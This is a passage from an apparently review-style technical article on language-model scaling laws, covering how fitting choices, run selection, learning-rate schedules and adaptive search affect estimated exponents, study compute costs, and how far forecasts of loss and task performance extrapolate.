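The largest differences between published slopes may come from choices about which runs to include. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80 layers. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and saved a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens.

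McLeish and colleagues could not easily sort these models into isoFLOP curves, so they used a surface fit and a version of Approach 1, which looks for the lowest loss at each level of compute. Many of the unusually wide or deep models were never the best at any budget, but the original Approach 1 still included some of them. Their version draws the convex hull beneath all the loss curves, like a string pulled tight from below, and keeps only the models it touches. The table shows the exponent for model size from each method.

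| Checkpoints in the fit | Convex hull | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Over 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Separate runs at half the learning rate, up to 100 billion tokens | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Learning rate decayed to zero, up to 110 billion tokens | 0.597 | 0.699 |

On the full set of checkpoints, the two methods give exponents that differ by 0.24, about as much as those in the Kaplan and Hoffmann laws. If both lines started from the same model size, their recommended sizes would differ by a factor of five after a thousandfold increase in compute.

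The value of 0.799 probably reflects missing data. At 20 tokens per parameter, 120 billion tokens would suit a model with 6 billion parameters, three times the largest in the suite. Every checkpoint beyond 120 billion tokens is therefore over-trained, and the lowest loss at each budget tends to come from the largest model that the budget can train for 120 billion tokens. That model's size grows in direct proportion to compute, which pulls the exponent towards 1. An isoFLOP curve with its minimum at the edge of the grid has the same fault.

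The effect of the learning rate looks smaller when the token ranges match. Halving the learning rate moved the convex-hull exponent by 0.014 relative to the original runs up to 100 billion tokens. Decay moved the exponent by about 0.10, more than Porian and colleagues found, but did not affect the surface fit.

McLeish and colleagues also picked five of their models that closely matched five of Chinchilla's in size, shape and number of tokens. Fitting only the five models from each set lowered the exponent for their own data from 0.697 to 0.632 and raised the exponent for the Chinchilla data from 0.513 to 0.612. A small sample can therefore bias the exponent in either direction, even when the selection looks reasonable.

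The best ratio of tokens to parameters that a fit gives can also depend on the range of ratios in the training runs. *(Mis)Fitting* refitted three datasets after removing the runs near 20 tokens per parameter. Fits to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave best ratios below 18 at budgets above 10^22 FLOPs, and fits to runs with at least 22 gave ratios above 22. Researchers who train models only near the ratio they expect may get that ratio because of the runs they chose.

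The optimizer's starting point can have a similar effect. When *(Mis)Fitting* started the optimizer from Hoffmann's published constants, it recovered almost exactly Hoffmann's law from the Chinchilla data, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. Changing the measure of fitting error mattered less than most other choices, but the recommended token counts still varied widely. Adding checkpoints from the middle of training made only some of the fits more stable.

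Readers often cannot tell which of these choices a study made. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 provided the losses or the models.

### A checklist for published fits

- **Data:** Does the paper give the size, token count, compute and final loss of every run, and say whether it counted embeddings and the output head?
- **Curves:** Does each isoFLOP curve have at least six models, a clear upward bend and a minimum well inside the sampled range?
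- **Centring:** Do the grids stay equally well centred from the smallest budget to the largest?
- **Coverage:** Do the runs extend well above and below the recommended token-to-parameter ratio?
- **Stability:** Does the slope stay about the same without the smallest budget, the largest budget or the outermost models?
- **Agreement:** Do parabolas and a surface fit recommend similar model sizes at the target budget? Similar exponents are not enough, because the intercepts can differ.
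- **Uncertainty:** Is the confidence interval believable? With a few hundred runs, an 80 per cent interval much narrower than 0.05 for the exponent needs an explanation.
- **Optimizer:** Does the paper report the starting points, confirm that the optimizer converged and give unrounded constants?

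## What does a reliable estimate cost, and how can the cost be cut?

Measuring the frontier is expensive because a study needs several compute budgets, several model sizes at each budget, several hyperparameter settings for each size, and ideally several random seeds for each setting. Five budgets, seven sizes, 64 settings and three seeds require 6,720 training runs.

Most of a study's compute goes to its largest budget, which takes 90 per cent of the total if each budget is ten times the last and all have the same number of runs. In this example the largest budget has 1,344 runs, so the whole study uses about 1,500 times as much compute as one of those runs. If the researchers already knew the best settings and trained each size once per budget, the study would use only about eight times as much compute as that one run. This is why most studies tune small models and use a rule to choose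 the settings for large ones. Few studies repeat runs with different seeds either. Lourie and colleagues, for example, used the same seeds for all of their roughly 3,800 runs.

### What published studies spent

Porian and colleagues report their compute use in unusual detail. A scaling study on one dataset took 1.54 × 10^20 FLOPs with a constant learning rate and 2.99 × 10^20 with cosine decay. The sweep that tuned the learning rate, batch size and β₂ took another 2.04 × 10^20. Together, the constant-rate study and the sweep used about 14 times the largest budget on their grid, 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs.

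In hindsight, the team could have found similar settings with models of at most 57 million parameters and a simple rule for β₂. That sweep would have used 1.44 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 7 per cent of the compute used in the actual one. The saving is large because the compute for a run grows with the square of model size when tokens grow in proportion to parameters. A 220-million-parameter run, the largest in the sweep, takes about 15 times as much compute as a 57-million-parameter run. But the team knew the smaller sweep would have been enough only because the larger models had followed the same trend.

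Checking the result also takes compute. Porian and colleagues trained one 901-million-parameter model to test their predicted loss. The run used about 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, half as much compute as the constant-rate study.

How much a study totalling 14 times its largest budget adds to the developer's compute depends on the size of the final training run. If the largest budget is 1 per cent of the final run, the study adds 14 per cent. If it is 0.1 per cent, the study adds 1.4 per cent, but the developer has to extrapolate ten times further.

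Other studies have used far more compute. The table combines the figures from Porian and colleagues with totals that Jha and colleagues compiled for several collections of runs. The total for Lourie and colleagues is calculated from their run counts and training lengths.

| Study | Runs | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues, tuning sweep | 566 | 5 million to 221 million | 2.0 × 10^20 |
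| Language models initialised from smaller trained models | 150 | 32 million to 1.2 billion | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| Lourie and colleagues, main experiment | 3,814 | 4 million to 268 million | about 3.6 × 10^21 |
| OpenEuroLLM, multilingual text | 349 | 206 million to 1.3 billion | 6.6 × 10^22 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues, English text | 909 | 48 million to 1.7 billion | 1.45 × 10^23 |
| Step Law, the part that Jha and colleagues used | 1,911 | 215 million to 1.1 billion | 1.45 × 10^23 |

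These totals are approximate. Jha and colleagues put Porian's sweep at 2.9 × 10^20 FLOPs, about 40 per cent above the original account.

The number of runs is a poor guide to how much compute a study uses. Lourie and colleagues trained four times as many models as Ajroldi and colleagues with about a fortieth of the compute. For the full Step Law project, Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total. They report using nearly a million Nvidia H800 GPU-hours, which they value at over $1 million. Training the 120 models they used to test the law at 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens took about 7 × 10^22 FLOPs, half as much compute as all 1,911 runs in the table.

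### How far small models stretch a budget

Small models need more tuning than large ones, but each run uses so little compute that the total is still modest. Lourie and colleagues estimate that a single run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. They needed 256 configurations per size for an accurate scaling law. The table shows how much compute 256 configurations would take at each size.

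| Parameters | Cost of 256 runs, in 1-billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.004 |
| 8 million | 0.016 |
| 17 million | 0.06 |
| 34 million | 0.25 |
| 67 million | 1 |
| 134 million | 4 |
| 268 million | 16 |

Lourie and colleagues fit their law using the four smallest model sizes, which together took a third of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Adding the 134-million-parameter models at the same intensity would make the study take 13 times as much compute.

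The team used this arithmetic when it compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers. It trained models at only three sizes, 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, because a few widely spaced sizes should give a better estimate of a trend than many close together. The 1,535 runs used about as much compute as 4.6 runs with 1 billion parameters, and the 256 runs at the largest size accounted for 86 per cent of it. Placing the layers before each processing block gave better scaling over the measured range, in line with current practice. According to the paper, the field originally took nearly three years to settle the question.

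### Dividing the runs across sizes

Training the same number of configurations at every model size is simple but probably wasteful. Lourie and colleagues derive a rule for dividing configurations among sizes, based on how much each size affects the prediction, how quickly tuning improves the loss at that size, and how much compute those runs use.

If the irreducible loss is known, the scaling law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and an ordinary line fit predicts a larger model's log loss as a weighted sum of the measured log losses. For four evenly spaced sizes and a prediction one step further, the weights are −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1, from smallest to largest. A measured loss that is 1 per cent too high at the largest size raises the prediction by 1 per cent. The same error at the smallest size makes the line too steep and lowers the prediction by half a per cent.

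Tuning improves the loss at the rate M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of runs and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Minimising the total effect of the tuning errors for a fixed amount of compute gives

M = (2·|h|·A / (γ·λ·c))^(γ/(γ+2))

where h is the weight of that size in the prediction, A is the scale of its tuning error, and c is the cost of one run. The constant λ is the same for every size and makes the total cost match the budget.

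Suppose each run takes four times as much compute as a run at the next smaller size, as happens when model size and tokens both double. If γ is 1 at the two largest sizes, the rule gives the largest size 21 per cent fewer runs than the next largest, but 3.2 times as much compute. Most runs should therefore be small, but much of the compute should go to the largest models in the fit.

Lourie and colleagues have not yet run an experiment designed this way, and a worked example suggests some caution. The example uses the compute for 256 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. It assumes that γ is 2 at the two smallest sizes and 1 at the others, that all the runs fall within the quadratic bowl around the best settings, and that the bowl is equally deep at every size. The rule then assigns about 6,700 runs to 4 million parameters, 225 to 17 million and 180 to 34 million, but only one to 8 million,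 where the weight is zero.

One untuned run would probably land far above the frontier. This matters only because the irreducible loss is unknown in real fits and has to be estimated from the curvature of the trend, which depends on the middle points too. The figure of 6,700 is also unrealistic because the derivation ignores noise from random seeds, which eventually makes further searching pointless.

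*Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (Chen, Ament and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planning a grid search for the best learning rate. Spreading the runs evenly across model sizes predicted the best rate for a larger model better than concentrating them on small models, because even many precise measurements at similar sizes do little to determine the scaling law's slope.

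### Using one run for several token budgets

The choice of learning-rate schedule can nearly halve the compute a study needs. A cosine schedule must be set to the length of the run in advance, so each token budget needs a separate run. If the budgets double each time, the shorter runs together use about as much compute as the longest one, which is why cosine decay doubled the compute used in Porian's study. With a constant learning rate, one long run passes through all the shorter budgets, and researchers only need to record its loss at each. This saved more compute on the two datasets than the tuning sweep used. But without decay, the losses are too high to estimate the frontier itself.

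Researchers can keep most of the saving and still decay the learning rate by training at a constant rate, saving a checkpoint shortly before each token budget is reached, and continuing from each checkpoint with a short cooldown in which the rate falls to zero. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, compared this with cosine decay after tuning the peak learning rate for both. A cooldown over the last 20 per cent of training gave almost the same loss as cosine decay at several training lengths. On a run of 20 billion tokens, a 5 per cent cooldown came close to matching it.

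With budgets that double and a 20 per cent cooldown, the whole series uses 1.2 times the compute of its longest run, while separate runs would use twice the compute of the longest run. The saving is greater when the budgets are closer together. Lourie and colleagues took eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each run and extended each by 25 per cent for the cooldown. The main run and its eight cooldowns used 2.1 times the compute of the main run alone, while eight separate runs would have used 5.6 times.

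The drawback is that all the token budgets on one run share its batch size, peak learning rate and other settings, although the best values change with training length. Lourie and colleagues could choose a different configuration for each budget because they had hundreds of configurations for most model sizes. A study with one configuration per size cannot do this, so its short budgets may have more excess loss than its long ones. Even with hundreds of configurations, Lourie and colleagues left the two shortest budgets out of the fit, which noticeably improved its predictions for larger models.

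### Letting earlier results choose the next run

A grid search fixes all its runs in advance, so it uses much of its compute on settings that earlier results could have ruled out. Bayesian optimisation chooses runs one at a time. After each run, it updates a statistical model that predicts the loss for every untried combination of settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A selection rule then picks the next run, usually one with a low predicted loss or a very uncertain prediction.

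Ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for the single best configuration, but a scaling-law fit needs a good configuration at every level of compute, so Jha and colleagues made two changes. They start the search with runs that use little compute and only allow configurations that need slightly more compute than the largest tried so far, so the search moves up the compute range gradually. They also use the statistical model to predict the losses of configurations that nobody has trained, then fit the law to the lowest losses among the real and predicted results.

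They tested the method on Ajroldi's 909 English-language runs and came close to the full grid's law using 1 to 10 per cent of its compute. With 1 per cent, the predicted loss at 10^25 FLOPs differed from the full grid's prediction by an average of 1.1 per cent, which is equivalent to a difference of roughly a fifth in compute by Qiu and colleagues' conversion. With 5 per cent, the difference in predicted loss was 0.2 per cent, and the estimated exponent was 0.1521, compared with 0.1518 from the full grid.

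These savings were measured by replaying finished experiments. The search could only choose from settings that Ajroldi and colleagues had already selected as reasonable, and it was judged by how well it reproduced the law from their grid. If the grid missed the frontier, a search that reproduced that law perfectly would miss it in the same way. The method also did badly on the Step Law runs, where it found few of the best configurations until it had tried nearly the whole grid. Jha and colleagues suspect that the many poor settings in that collection skewed the statistical model.

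*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Step Law team) presents SL², a method that chooses runs by how much they would improve a prediction for large models. SL² starts with a few of the runs that need the least compute and finds several versions of the law that fit them about equally well. It then looks for a run within the compute budget that would resolve the differences that matter most at the target scale, since a run for which every version predicts the same result cannot help to choose between them. This makes practical use of the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found in published fits.

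SL² divides the expected benefit of each run by its compute raised to the power 0.4, so a run that uses 100 times as much compute needs about six times the expected benefit to be chosen. Across 65 scaling laws from eight kinds of experiment, the method often predicted the large runs nearly as well as a fit to all the data, with about 10 per cent of the compute. On the Step Law data, 1 per cent of the compute was enough to find a good learning rate and batch size for the model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

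SL² succeeded on the same data where the other method failed, probably because SL² fits a formula with learning rate and batch size as inputs, so even a badly tuned run provides information. Jha and colleagues fit only the lowest losses, so they have to find good settings first. However, SL² depends more on having the right formula, and its tests also used finished runs.

Chen and colleagues tested their method, power-law entropy search, on new training runs as well. It estimates how the best value of a hyperparameter changes with model size and data, assuming the power law

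best value = k·N^a·D^b

The method draws many plausible loss surfaces from its statistical model and finds the best setting on each at several scales. If the best setting differs between surfaces, k, a and b are uncertain. The method then picks the run expected to reduce that uncertainty most for its cost, and the search can stop once the prediction for the target model is precise enough.

For the new runs, the team trained language models with 9.4 million to 600 million parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. To find a learning rate that gave the best attainable loss at the largest scale, the search needed less than a tenth of the compute that grid search and two other methods did. In a separate test on a simulation fitted to the Step Law runs, a search for the learning-rate law also recovered the batch-size law, probably because mostly the same runs are informative about both settings.

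The new runs show that the search works in practice, but their setup would not suit estimating the frontier. They all used batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens per update. At that batch size, the smallest model would have had fewer than 50 updates, a more extreme version of the fixed-batch problem in Kaplan's small runs. Even if the learning-rate law is correct for that batch size, the small models may be far above the frontier. The method also estimates only the best settings, so researchers need further runs to measure how the loss falls with compute.

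### Why a search can reach the frontier and miss the best size

CARBS, an older method from the AI company Imbue, tries to measure how loss depends on model size and every other setting in a single search. It models both the performance and the cost of each configuration and searches close to the best trade-off between them found so far. Imbue's *Scaling Laws For Every Hyperparameter Via Cost-Aware HPO* describes a search that tuned 19 settings over 340 runs, with models of 19 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The team then grouped the results by compute, drew isoFLOP curves, and obtained the same exponents for model size and tokens as Hoffmann and colleagues had found on the same dataset.

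Hoffmann and colleagues used 50 model sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, and nine training lengths, and held the other hyperparameters fixed. CARBS used smaller models and fewer runs, so Imbue infers that it needed less compute, but gives no total in FLOPs.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), an independent comparison by researchers in Freiburg and Jülich, was less favourable. It tests both the choice of runs and the method of extrapolation. The team trained over 1,000 language models and over 1,000 models that match images with text, then fitted a predictor that estimates the loss of any configuration. Training 100 of the language models took about 3,500 GPU-hours on average, while the predictor takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, so the team could repeat every search with ten different random seeds.

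The team tested CARBS, random search and two grid designs from the Chinchilla study, one that trains a fixed set of model sizes for different lengths and one that uses isoFLOP curves. The searches could use runs of at most 10^19 FLOPs for language models and 2 × 10^16 for the image-text models. The team then compared the forecasts with results at 20 times those limits.

No combination of search and extrapolation was best in every test. With runs chosen by CARBS, for example, the Chinchilla surface predicted the loss of the image-text models much better than a simple power law did, but the power law was more accurate for language models. The surface did best overall, but it failed to predict the best size of the image-text models because the usual approximation C ≈ 6ND does not hold for their two-part architecture.

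CARBS found runs that traced the frontier most closely, but it predicted the best model size poorly. Both results follow from how little the loss changes with model size near the optimum. A model twice the best size has almost the same loss, so a search for low loss may settle on either size.

That choice hardly affects a forecast of the loss but can make a forecast of model size badly wrong. A twofold error in model size at one end of a hundredfold range of compute changes the model-size exponent by 0.15, more than half the gap between the Kaplan and Hoffmann exponents, while barely changing the loss exponent.

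CARBS also avoids the clearly oversized and undersized models that an isoFLOP curve needs, because they perform badly for the compute they use. *ScAn-Bench* found that the two grid designs, which deliberately include such models, gave accurate sizes when combined with a direct power-law fit. Imbue may have succeeded with CARBS because its 340 runs happened to cover a wide enough range of sizes, but one successful replication can't show how often that happens.

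The benchmark's predictor is too imprecise to resolve small differences in loss. On language models it had not seen, its root-mean-square error was 0.27, more than ten times the difference in loss between the best size and twice that size at 10^20 FLOPs. Much of that error probably comes from badly configured models, whose losses are hard to predict. All the methods were tested on the same predicted losses, so the comparison is fair, but the best sizes in the simulation may differ from those of real models.

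If each compute budget is double the previous one and has its own separate runs, training one model of the right size at every budget uses about twice the largest budget in total. Training seven sizes at every budget uses about 14 times the largest budget. A developer who only needs to forecast the loss can save most of that difference by concentrating on sizes near the expected optimum. Even with adaptive search, though, a developer who has to decide how large a model to build must train at least some models that turn out to be the wrong size.

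## How far beyond the measured range can the fitted frontier be trusted?

Careful tuning and a sensible choice of runs bring a study close to the frontier, but only up to its largest compute budget. Beyond that, a forecast depends on the fitted formula

L(C) = E + K·C^(−a)

where E is the irreducible loss, K is a coefficient and a is the scaling exponent. Small errors in the measured losses disturb all three constants. Far from the data, the error in E matters most.

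### Why distant forecasts depend on the irreducible loss

If a fit has the right irreducible loss E and the right loss at its largest budget, C₀, but its exponent is off by δ, its predicted reducible loss is wrong by a factor of (C/C₀)^δ. Exponent uncertainty therefore widens a forecast with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes. But the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows, so the error in nats peaks and then declines. If the exponent is 0.15 and the largest run has a reducible loss of 0.75 nats, an exponent error of 0.01 changes the predicted loss by at most about 0.02 nats, at roughly 800 times the compute of that run.

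At very large budgets, the predicted loss is close to the fitted E, so any error in E carries over almost fully to the forecast. If the fitted E is 0.1 nats too low, the forecast will be about 0.1 nats too low as well.

Runs that end with a loss far above the irreducible loss, E, provide little information about E. In the earlier example, the exponent is 0.15 and the reducible loss is 1.5 nats at 10^18 FLOPs. If E is 1.7 nats, frontier runs at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs end at losses of 3.200, 2.762 and 2.452 nats, and a curve with three constants fits these points exactly. The table shows the forecasts when the middle run ends 0.01 nats too high or too low. An error of that size is at the low end of the noise that Czech and colleagues used to match real experiments.

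| | True frontier | Middle run 0.01 too high | Middle run 0.01 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted exponent | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.174 |
| Loss at 10^21 FLOPs | 2.23 | 2.21 | 2.25 |
| Loss at 10^22 | 2.08 | 2.03 | 2.12 |
| Loss at 10^24 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| Loss at 10^26 | 1.79 | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.84 |

A higher middle point makes the curve look straighter, so the loss seems to have further to fall before it flattens. The error is harmless at ten times the largest budget. But at 10^24 FLOPs, the optimistic fit predicts a loss that would actually take about 70 times as much compute to reach. More runs would average out some of the noise, but the estimate of E would still depend on a slight bend in the curve.

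Lourie and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. They fitted several independent laws, each to 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data but diverged far from it, and they gave widely varying estimates of the irreducible loss. They conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to saturate.

A curve is much easier to extrapolate once it has begun to level off. In the fixed-data experiments of Kim and colleagues, the largest model is within 0.04 nats of the fitted limit, while the smallest is about 0.35 nats above it. That helps explain why their estimate of the limit was so stable with only four model sizes.

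For ordinary pretraining, the irreducible loss E remains uncertain even with data from the largest open models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the losses of publicly released models and estimates E at 0.593 bits per byte, for predictions made with 512 bytes of context. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. At about four bytes per token, the gap is roughly 0.12 nats per token. The measured loss is an upper limit on E, but there is no comparable lower limit.

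### Forecasts that succeeded

Porian and colleagues tested their scaling laws with a single run at about 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, using the model size, learning rate and batch size given by those laws. The run reached a loss of 2.943, on the predicted trend. This tested the whole procedure, because one run had to match a trend fitted to the interpolated minima of isoFLOP curves. But its compute budget was only about three times the largest in the fit.

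Later tests extrapolated further. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of particle-physics models, fitted a law to 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, using the best run from a sweep of learning rates and seeds for each. The largest budget was 3 × 10^18 FLOPs. The team then trained five more models with up to 113 times that much compute, and the law predicted each model's loss to within 1 per cent.

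Marin, an open project that publishes its language-model experiments as it runs them, registered a forecast of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model before training it with 10^23 FLOPs. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run, and the final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the prediction. The recipe set the learning rate by a fixed rule, so the forecast's accuracy also depended on that rule holding over the extrapolated range.

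On the Chinchilla frontier, a 300-fold increase in compute ending at 10^23 FLOPs lowers the loss by about 18 per cent, so an error of 0.2 per cent is small compared with the predicted change. Loss falls so slowly at this scale that a 0.2 per cent error in loss corresponds to roughly 9 per cent in compute, and a 1 per cent error to about 50 per cent. By that standard, Marin's next forecasts were good but less precise. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that two mixture-of-experts models, trained with about 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, each came within 1 per cent of the forecast loss.

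Marin then publicly forecast the performance of a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Its 18 trillion training tokens imply about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the forecast was based on runs 300 times smaller and was a lower bound on performance, because the team would keep improving the model during training. The run finished on 5 November 2026, after at least one update to the data mix. Beating the forecast would therefore be weak evidence that the curve was right, although a clear shortfall would be evidence against it.

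These successes are compatible with the divergence that Lourie and colleagues found. Each forecast extended to at most about 300 times the compute of the runs it was based on. In the worked example, the error 100 times beyond the data is only about 2 per cent of the loss. Lourie and colleagues also predicted models eight times larger than any in their fit, which took about 64 times the compute. Teams may also publicise good forecasts more readily than bad ones. Registering a forecast in advance stops a team from adjusting it later, but it doesn't show how many other forecasts failed.

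### Ranking two learning procedures

A forecast can be accurate enough to plan a run but not to choose between two procedures, whose losses may differ by only 1 or 2 per cent. Lourie and colleagues, for example, compared normalization layers placed before each processing block (pre-norm) with layers placed after it (post-norm). They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller model sizes and tested them on the largest, which had 134 million parameters.

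When each architecture had its own irreducible loss, the fitted scaling laws predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at scales beyond those tested, but when the two shared one irreducible loss, the laws predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. Both fits predicted the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so the data could not show which ranking was right.

The formula's predicted ranking at large compute depends on whether the procedures share an irreducible loss E. If each has its own E, the procedure with the lower E will have the lower loss once compute is large enough, whatever its exponent and coefficient. If they share E, the procedure with the larger exponent will. If the exponents are equal too, the ranking never changes, and the better procedure reduces the compute needed to reach any given loss by the same factor.

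Very small differences in E can reverse a ranking. If procedure B has 5 per cent more reducible loss than procedure A at every budget, but its fitted E is 0.02 nats lower, B overtakes A once A's reducible loss falls to 0.4 nats. In the example above, that happens at about 7 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 70 times the largest run. But an error of 0.01 nats in one run moved the fitted E by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, so such a predicted crossover could easily be an artefact.

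Sharing E is defensible when both procedures train on the same text, since the text's inherent unpredictability is the same for both. But a fitted E also includes limits of the architecture and optimizer, as noted in the guide for particle physicists, and those could differ between the procedures. If they do, a shared E would hide a real crossover.

Lourie and colleagues favoured pre-norm because it scaled better near the measured range and was easier to tune. Post-norm's scaling law fitted less well, even though it had about 510 configurations at each of the two smaller sizes, compared with 128 for pre-norm. The prediction that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at larger budgets therefore relied on the weaker fit. In other comparisons, it is sensible to rank procedures at budgets within or slightly beyond the measured range, and to treat a distant crossover as unproven if it disappears when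 the procedures are fitted with the same irreducible loss. If a decision depends on the crossover, both procedures need to be trained at a larger scale.

### Are the exponents universal?

Extrapolation would be much easier if theory supplied the exponents. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that it does for current language models, and that changes to data or architecture mainly alter the coefficients. They write the loss as

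L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

τ measures training progress as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers, and L₀ is the irreducible loss. They attribute the exponent of one third to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, the gradients shrink as a power law during training. The width term comes from packing more features into the network than it has dimensions, which makes them interfere. The depth term comes from averaging the errors of many similar layers.

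The rest follows by algebra. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, and choosing the best width and depth for a given N combines the last two loss terms into one proportional to N^(−1/3). If training progress grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the first term becomes proportional to D^(−1/3). With α and β both equal to one third, the earlier formulas for the frontier give

N_opt ∝ C^(1/2) and L_opt − E ∝ C^(−1/6)

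The predicted loss exponent of 0.167 lies between the 0.154 and 0.178 implied by the two Chinchilla fits. Liu and Gore also fitted the formula to the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families. When they let the training-time exponent vary in four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. They acknowledge that the hypothesis needs more verification and that the Pythia evidence for width and depth is less conclusive.

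Knowing the exponent would remove most of the uncertainty about E. In the three-run example, if the exponent is fixed at its true value, an error of 0.01 nats in any one run moves E by less than 0.02. But if it is fixed at one sixth (about 0.167) when the true value is 0.15, the estimate of E rises from 1.70 to 1.81, and the fitted curve still passes within 0.005 nats of all three losses. A good fit with a fixed exponent is therefore only weak evidence that the exponent is right.

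Measured exponents vary. Porian and colleagues found a loss exponent of about 0.1 for tuned transformers trained without learning-rate decay, and with decay the loss seemed to fall faster as compute increased. This suggests that a training choice can affect the slope, though the fitted exponent also depends on the estimate of E. For model size, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.5 for language models. Porian and colleagues cite measured values of 0.35 for multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network, and 0.578, which DeepSeek obtained for transformers on the OpenWebText2 dataset. The theory may not cover multilayer perceptrons, and Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's figure reflects repeated training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also reports different loss exponents for transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network.

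The evidence from optimizers is more favourable to universality. Liu and Gore note that Muon appears to give a constant speedup over Adam, with a similar exponent. This matches the steady advantage that Qiu and colleagues found when they scaled hyperparameters correctly.

*Universal scaling law* (2026) claims universality only within a family of models trained at one token-to-parameter ratio. It finds the same compute exponent at every fixed fraction of the training run, including the end, so checkpoints from partway through training can help determine the law. This result does not establish whether another architecture or dataset would have the same exponent, so it does not justify using one sixth in place of a measured value. A more cautious use of the theory is to fit the data once with a free exponent and once with the exponent fixed at one sixth, and to trust the forecast only as far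 as the two fits agree.

### From loss to task performance

People usually want to know what a larger model will be able to do, which they can't read directly from a loss forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' experiments. Only 18 of them (39 per cent) showed performance improving smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, got worse, or changed direction. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, switching from web text to computer code reversed which of two training datasets seemed to give faster improvement.

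Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers score the task. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) tried three formats for the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. With the standard format, compute explained only 28 per cent of the variation in the loss on the answers. It explained 61 per cent when they counted the model's probability for each answer's full text as well as its letter, while the best accuracy stayed at about 81 per cent.

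They then forecast accuracy in two steps. A scaling law predicts the loss on the task from compute, and an S-shaped curve converts that loss into accuracy. Both steps introduce error, and the second can magnify the error from the first. If accuracy rises from 30 to 70 per cent while the task loss falls by 0.3 nats, an error of 0.03 nats in the loss becomes an error of about 4 percentage points in accuracy. The same loss error has little effect on the forecast when accuracy is near chance or near its maximum. Small models also provide little information about the S-shaped curve, because their scores are still close to chance. In the Delphi suite, scores were close to chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, so Marin fitted the curve to models from other developers. This assumes that loss converts into accuracy in the same way for those models as for the Delphi models.

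Loss is a safer guide to task performance when the models being compared were trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues found that pre-norm and post-norm models followed the same trend of accuracy against loss on several easy tasks. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs that repeated their data and runs that added paraphrases also fell on a single curve of benchmark performance against loss. But average loss leaves out useful detail. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted task performance better from individual token probabilities than from their average.

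Researchers can also skip the loss and fit task performance directly to compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) did this with runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted accuracy at up to 6.7 times that budget, with an average error below 3 percentage points. It left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the method cannot forecast a task on which every small model scores near chance. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted how often models solve problems that require a written-out answer. Its forecasts were useful only when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

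## Can a few ready-made models stand in for a measured frontier?

Thousands of trained language models are free to download, while most research groups cannot afford a sweep at every model size. Many studies therefore rely on ad hoc reference points, which are models used as comparisons or data points because they are available, not because anyone has shown that they lie on the compute-optimal frontier. Whether this works depends on whether the researcher needs to predict a ranking (such as which of two datasets will produce the better large model), a level (such as the loss that a given amount of compute will achieve, or the compute that a new optimizer saves), or a slope (the rate at which performance improves with compute).

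A single released model puts an upper bound on the frontier's loss at the compute budget used to train it. If the model reached a loss of 2.5 nats with 10^21 FLOPs, the frontier for its learning procedure is at or below 2.5 nats at that budget. Any stronger conclusion requires knowing something about the model's excess loss.

### Released model families

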